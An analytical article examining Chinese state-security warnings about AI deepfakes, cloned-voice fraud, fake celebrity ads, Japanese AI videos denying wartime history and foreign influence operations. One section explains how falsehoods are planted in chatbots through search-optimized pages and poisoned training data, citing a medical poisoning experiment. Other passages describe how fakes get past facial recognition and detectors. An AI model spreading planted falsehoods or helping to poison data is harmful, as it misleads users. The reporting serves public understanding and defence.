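At 25 frames a second, the software has 40 milliseconds to process each frame. The blinks and head turns on screen are the swindler's own, so asking a suspicious caller to blink proves little. Asking the caller to pass a hand in front of the face or turn fully to the side is a better test, because the software has to fill in parts of the face hidden from the camera, though better tools pass these tests more often. The ministry's advice to check through another channel, such as calling back or meeting in person, is sounder because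 it doesn't depend on spotting a flaw.

Someone making an advertisement has no such time limit and can discard any take that looks wrong. CCTV reporters watched staff at a Beijing AI company upload a portrait, a product photo and a short description and get a finished sales video about five minutes later. The company restricts requests for videos of celebrities, but some online shops told CCTV they would make one of any star for a fee.

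### What courts and police have recorded

Two criminal cases in the OECD's incident database involve fake faces, but the deception differs from the kind in the ministry's posts. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* describes a university student in Changsha who bought face-forging tools online and animated victims' faces. Working with fraud and money-laundering groups, the student used the videos to get past facial recognition on payment platforms. The group stole more than 50,000 yuan, and the student went to prison. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*, police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 such videos to register fake accounts and run scams. The database labels both summaries as AI-generated, and neither includes a case number, so they are weaker evidence than a judgment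 or police notice.

In both cases the fake face had to fool software. Phoning a relative to check, as the ministry advises, would not have helped the victims, though keeping their face data from criminals might have. Müller and Choong cite a well-known $25 million theft as an example of deceiving a person on a live call. A finance worker in Hong Kong paid out after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

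Jiang Guoli, head of the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau, described the police response on July 24, two days after the voice-cloning post. The Beijing News reported that police analysts look for suspicious patterns, such as frequent video calls from strangers, video requests from abroad and face images being retrieved repeatedly within a short time. They pass warnings to local officers, who try to stop the victim from paying. The police had also added an AI check to the national anti-fraud app, where users can upload a suspicious video, recording or picture.

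Jiang gave no accuracy figure for the tool. The detector that Müller and Choong used as a benchmark was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% of the time on fakes from the type of system described in the four steps above. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often fail on fakes from unfamiliar systems. An upload tool also needs a file, so it is of little use during an unrecorded call.

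In the first half of 2026 the police inspected AI services more than 600 times and took more than 30 enforcement actions, ranging from warnings to shutdowns. Jiang listed impersonation of acquaintances and authority figures among the main AI crimes, but the newspaper's account gives no figures for AI fraud cases or total losses, so it doesn't show how common the cloned-relative scam is in China.

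Fake celebrity advertising is easier to document because it happens in public. Guangming Daily reported on November 6 that internet regulators had removed more than 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts in a clean-up of AI impersonation. The clean-up also covered false stories about celebrities' health. CCTV reported that judges in Beijing's Haidian district reviewed published AI infringement cases from January 2024 to June 2026 and found that nearly 80% concerned the right to one's likeness.

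The penalties are often small. City News Service's *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back* cites a CCTV report that compensation was typically below 10,000 yuan, less than 1% of the estimated sales in Wu's case. The article also describes a tougher response in Beijing, where a company was fined 200,000 yuan for an advertisement with an AI-made image of a well-known anchorwoman.

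### The laws the ministry cites

In July the ministry cited the Civil Code, which protects a person's voice by applying the rules on portraits, and said that cloning an identifiable voice without explicit permission infringes that person's rights. It also cited the interim measures on generative AI services and the Deep Synthesis Provisions as the basis for a list of providers' duties, including identity checks, traceable marks and "verification of authorization". The verification duty goes further than the Provisions, which don't require providers to check that users have obtained consent.

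In its October post on data, the ministry cited the laws on data security, cybersecurity and personal information. In November it cited the Deep Synthesis Provisions again and praised the Cyberspace Administration's campaign against the misuse of AI.

Neither the July nor the November post names the Labeling Measures, although Jiang did mention them on July 24, so the ministry missed a chance to tell readers what a label can and can't do. The fake videos of Wu carried a notice that they contained AI-generated content, but people still bought the product. CCTV likewise found that labeled videos of "Xiaohai", a type of AI-generated poor boy, persuaded viewers to buy goods out of sympathy. A label shows that a video contains AI-generated content, but not whether the person in it agreed to appear or whether the story is true.

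### Why an intelligence service warns about shopping scams

The ministry's explanation is that the same tools could harm the state. In November it said that forged official statements could deepen distrust in society and that people with ulterior motives could turn deepfakes into "a potential threat" to national security. These concerns are reasonable, but the ministry didn't connect any of the frauds it described to a foreign intelligence service.

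The ministry also didn't treat the frauds as its own responsibility. In November it told people whose face or voice had been stolen to preserve the evidence and assert their rights under the law, and it reserved its hotline for suspected uses of deep synthesis that endanger national security. This division of responsibility matches its legal powers, and its duty to educate the public gives it some reason to publish such advice.

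Outside analysts have written about the ministry's publicity in general rather than these three posts. Purbrick's argument that the campaign breeds suspicion of foreigners doesn't fit the posts well, since those from July and November don't mention foreigners. His other suggestion, that the ministry wants to look less secretive and win public support, fits better. The October and November posts began with subjects already popular on social media and offered practical advice, most of it sensible. Readers who come for help with a suspicious phone call are also more likely to see the ministry's next post about spies.

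## Claims of AI rumors and foreign cognitive warfare in 2026

On July 26, 2026, four days after its voice-cloning post, the ministry accused right-wing groups in Japan of using AI to mass-produce lies about the war. The post cited claims such as "the Nanjing Massacre is a lie", which deny that Japanese troops killed huge numbers of civilians and prisoners after capturing the city in December 1937. It also named a website, listed prices and credited a Japanese newspaper, the Asahi Shimbun. A year earlier, the ministry had warned of foreign deepfakes without naming a country.

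### Videos at 5,000 yen each

According to the ministry, the clients advertise on CrowdWorks, a Japanese site for hiring freelancers, and ask for videos "criticizing China". They send detailed instructions, and the freelancer uses simple prompts in AI software to make a video within minutes. Clients pay 5,000 yen (a little over $30) for a 30-second video falsifying the history of the invasion. Negative content about China also earns 1,000 yen per thousand views, more than three times the rate for ordinary videos, plus a bonus for reaching a target. If a client paid both rates, a clip with 100,000 views would earn 105,000 yen.

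The ministry attributed these prices to Asahi but gave no headline or date. Reporting from outside China supports the general picture. Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan*, a South Korean account of an Asahi report of May 8, describes video platforms full of clips that praise Japan and criticize foreigners, often with no indication of whether they are fact or fiction. Their makers target elderly viewers for clicks and profit.

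The evidence for the exact prices is weaker. 人民網's *動画1本5000円、日本右翼がAIで嘘を大量生産* (2026) also gives the 5,000 yen price in its headline and credits an Asahi investigation. But 人民網 is the Japanese-language site of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and was relaying another Chinese outlet. The prices are therefore best treated as a Chinese account of what Asahi found. A report carried by the trading platform Webull adds that Asahi traced at least 14 recruitment notices to one CrowdWorks client.

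Payment by the view suggests that at least the freelancers are motivated by money. In April, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had already called the videos a "profit chain" in a story listed in WorldBrief's *Click-driven hate* (2026). The clients could still have political aims. The report on Webull says the same outsourcing chain promoted right-wing politicians, and that Japanese internet users suspected a political mastermind. Identifying the clients would help settle this, but the ministry didn't name any.

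### The 56 billion yen

For its largest figure, the Chinese ministry cited the Japanese foreign ministry's public budget data rather than Asahi. The post said that Japan had spent more than 56 billion yen (very roughly $350 million) since 2015 on "overseas strategic communication", and that the money was specifically for smearing China, including by playing down Japan's war guilt. It then gave the price of a video.

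The post shows no connection between the two, such as a contract, grant or payment from the Japanese government to a CrowdWorks client. Under its strategic communication policy, Japan also funds ordinary public diplomacy, such as the Japan House cultural centers in London, Los Angeles and São Paulo, so the claim that all the money goes on attacking China is doubtful. The spending also began years before a freelancer could make a video from a few prompts.

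Later accounts added the missing link between the 56 billion yen and the AI videos. The headline of an article by 于 (2026), *日本投入560亿日元专门抹黑中国，用AI伪造视频、篡改侵华历史*, mentions both, though the article itself discusses only the prices. OECD's *Japanese Right-Wing Groups Use AI to Falsify Historical Videos Targeting China* (2026) goes further and says that "significant government budgets" funded the videos. That summary is AI-generated, but readers could easily mistake it for independent confirmation because it appears in an international organization's database.

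The ministry's account of the history is well supported by the sources it cites, which are the judgment of the postwar Tokyo tribunal, diaries kept by foreigners in Nanjing and survivors' testimony. It is much less clear that the videos are cognitive warfare against China, since the ones Asahi described were aimed at viewers in Japan. The ministry said that such material "may" flow back into China, mislead young people and contaminate the data used to train Chinese AI models, but it gave no example of any of these happening.

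Fakes have also targeted Japan. OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Insulting Emperor Hirohito Spark Diplomatic Row Between China and Japan* (2025) describes AI videos on Chinese social media that demeaned Japan's wartime emperor and led to official protests from Tokyo. The videos' popularity in China is not evidence that Beijing commissioned them, and claims that Tokyo commissioned fakes should be held to the same standard.

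### Planting falsehoods in chatbots

The worry about training data had come up before. A falsehood can reach a chatbot's answer through the text developers train the model on or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering. A web search is the faster route, and a few pages may be enough if hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

A text that circulated on July 6, 2026 warned that the AI people use every day may have been "poisoned". It discussed the abuse of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web pages so that chatbots will repeat them. Sellers can use GEO to get chatbots to recommend shoddy goods, and the text said that hostile anti-China forces abroad "may" use it to spread political rumors. According to the credit line, Xinhua's WeChat account compiled the text from ministry material, so the wording can't safely be attributed to the ministry,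 though some readers took it for a ministry post.

The ministry said in an August 2025 post on training data that harmful output rises by 11.2% when false text makes up just 0.01% of the data, and by 7.2% when it makes up 0.001%. The numbers match an experiment that Daniel Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, in which they planted vaccine misinformation in the training data of a small language model. The experiment shows that small amounts of misinformation can do harm, at least in medicine, but it has no bearing on whether a foreign government has tried this with Chinese politics.

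In October, the People's Daily article *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (2026) presented the threat as having already happened. It said that leading international models call the Nanjing Massacre the "fall of Nanjing" when asked in Japanese, and it blamed coordinated efforts by right-wing groups to plant biased material in training data. But it also said that AI systems often draw on records from Japan's National Archives that play down sensitive details. A model trained on a lot of Japanese text could pick up euphemisms from such sources without anyone planting them.

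### Chen Yixin's six risks

The ministry's broadest statement on AI came on September 13, when Caixin and other outlets carried an article by the minister, Chen Yixin, from the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI a strategic industry and wants China to lead in it. Bloomberg's report, which Business Standard published as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI.

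Chen listed six risks, the first of them to political security. On this risk, Chen said hostile forces and "people with ulterior motives" use deepfakes, AI-written text and bots to wage public-opinion and cognitive warfare against China. The other five were AI-assisted hacking, the theft and leaking of secrets, foreign controls on technology, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare.

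Some English reports say that adversaries "could" do this, but the Chinese text states it as a fact, which requires more evidence than a warning about the future. The only figures under this heading are about how widely AI is used in China, which had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, together using more than 140 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day. Chen named no country, operation or video.

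Chen was more specific elsewhere in the list. The section on hacking names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the section on warfare cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. But Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen also didn't mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

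### Why AI might change cognitive warfare

Chinese scholars have made the theoretical case more carefully than the ministry. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* that earlier technology mostly improved how propaganda spread, while people still had to create it. A professional might need hours or days to produce a good article or video, and the result depended on how well they understood the audience. Generative AI removes much of this limit, since one person can now produce material on a chosen theme in minutes.

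Jia and Wang expect two further effects. The first resembles evolution, in that a propagandist can release thousands of varied AI-generated messages, most of which will disappear while the few that suit people of a particular nationality, class or level of education keep spreading. A propagandist who writes only ten messages has to guess which will work. Jia and Wang cite a US navy secretary who said in 2023 that China used "slave labor" to build warships. They think this claim had almost no effect, but that some variants might succeed if AI produced thousands of them.

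The second effect is lasting pollution. False and worthless material crowds out reliable information and is then absorbed and repeated by AI tools. To demonstrate the first step, Jia and Wang had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write ten short fake news items about the discovery of alien life, complete with invented data, institutions and quotations. They didn't show the items to anyone, so the test demonstrates that fakes are easy to produce but not that they persuade people.

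The evolution argument also depends on distribution, because thousands of variants are useful only if people see them and the propagandist or the audience can pass on the successful ones. China blocks most large foreign platforms and requires users of domestic platforms to register under their real names, which makes distribution harder for outsiders. Jia and Wang write that Western propaganda attacking China's official version of history has become less effective over the past decade. They expect AI to reverse that trend but give no example of this happening.

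Jia and Wang treat the United States as the main aggressor and complain that Western countries falsely accuse China of the same thing. But their reasoning applies to any attacker, since text and video that are cheap to produce would help a Chinese operation as much as an American one.

### Foreign operations aimed at China

Foreign governments do run covert influence operations against China. In March 2024, Joel Schectman and Christopher Bing of Reuters reported, citing three former US officials, that President Trump had authorized a secret CIA campaign in 2019. A small team used fake identities on Chinese social media to spread negative stories about Xi Jinping's government, such as claims that Party members were hiding money overseas. The CIA declined to comment. Reuters couldn't establish what effect the campaign had or whether it was still running. The report doesn't mention AI, and the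 campaign began before today's text and video generators existed.

In *Unheard Voice* (2022), the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, described another pro-American operation that used AI. Its fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces as profile pictures, criticized China, Russia and Iran but mainly targeted people in Central Asia and the Middle East. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military.

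Chinese authorities have sometimes named alleged foreign operatives. In October 2025, police in Xiamen published the names and photographs of 18 people they described as members of a psychological warfare unit of Taiwan's military, and offered rewards for information on them. Taiwan's government rejected the accusations. The ministry hasn't given comparable details about who made the foreign deepfakes it has warned about.

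### China-linked operations abroad

The public evidence of AI use is stronger for operations linked to China. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments in several languages. The operators also used it to write replies to those comments so that the posts appeared to attract discussion, but few real users responded. They had ChatGPT draft performance reviews of their work as well.

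In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT account linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with reports to edit, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. According to OpenAI, the wider effort also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad and appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI had unusually direct evidence because it could see what the user typed, but it relied partly on the user's own description for the size of the operation.

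In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released documents describing a system that the Chinese company GoLaxy built to track public opinion and generate tailored propaganda. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or building psychological profiles. Beijing rejects such accusations. After Graphika reported in 2024 on Chinese accounts posing as American voters, the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the findings as prejudiced and said China had no intention of interfering in the US election.

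These cases make the ministry's warning more plausible in one respect, because they show the technique Chen described is practical and cheap. Weibo or Douyin could publish similar details, such as sample posts, about any foreign accounts they remove.

### What the police have found

Police cases involving AI rumors inside China, however, look more like the work of lone individuals than of organized networks. According to The Beijing News, the 170 or so cases from the first half of 2026 involved only about 190 people, or just over one person per case.

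In nine of the ten cases published on November 24, the police said the person wanted attention, followers or traffic, and in one of those nine the aim was to sell goods in a livestream. In the tenth, a fan with a grievance forged a celebrity's post. Besides the collapsing bridge, the fakes included a flooded night market in Guangzhou, a factory making toxic artificial rice, a norovirus outbreak across four provinces and a student whose exam paper someone had supposedly swapped. The case closest to national security was an invented seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan, which the police also attributed to attention-seeking. No foreign actor appears in any of the ten cases.

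Police took criminal measures against the people behind the bridge video, the flood video and a set of images of a fake police officer, and gave the others administrative punishments. The police notice cites a public order law that allows up to 10 days' detention for spreading rumors. It also cites a criminal offense that covers false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies and carries up to seven years in prison if the consequences are serious.

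The absence of foreigners doesn't disprove the ministry's claims. The police chose these cases to deter the public, and they can most easily catch people who live in China and post under accounts tied to their real identities. Someone working for a foreign agency from abroad would be harder to catch, and the case would probably go to state security. But the records suggest that an alarming AI video on a Chinese platform is much more likely to come from someone chasing views than from a spy.

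### A secret threat or a label for dissent

The ministry's claims could be true even though it has published so little. The CIA campaign stayed secret for about five years, and AI would make a new one cheaper to run. Chinese security officials may know of operations that journalists have not found.

Critics have reason to suspect that invoking the threat also serves a domestic purpose. Chen's first risk covers "people with ulterior motives" as well as hostile forces, and lists stirring up antagonism alongside fabricating rumors. A person could fit both descriptions without any link to a foreign government. The ministry has also treated gloomy talk about the economy as a security problem, in a text that Cowhig translated in 2024 under the title "No Trash Talking the PRC Economy!" When people in several cities protested against COVID controls in November 2022, some officials and nationalist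 commentators blamed foreign forces, although the protesters had obvious grievances of their own.

In these examples, officials readily blame outsiders for discontent. None of the examples shows that the authorities have punished a particular critic for AI "cognitive warfare", and the police describe all ten of their cases as fabrication or impersonation rather than political criticism.

Both explanations could be right. Two of Reuters' sources said the CIA campaign was meant to make China's leaders paranoid, so that they would waste resources hunting for intruders on their tightly controlled internet.
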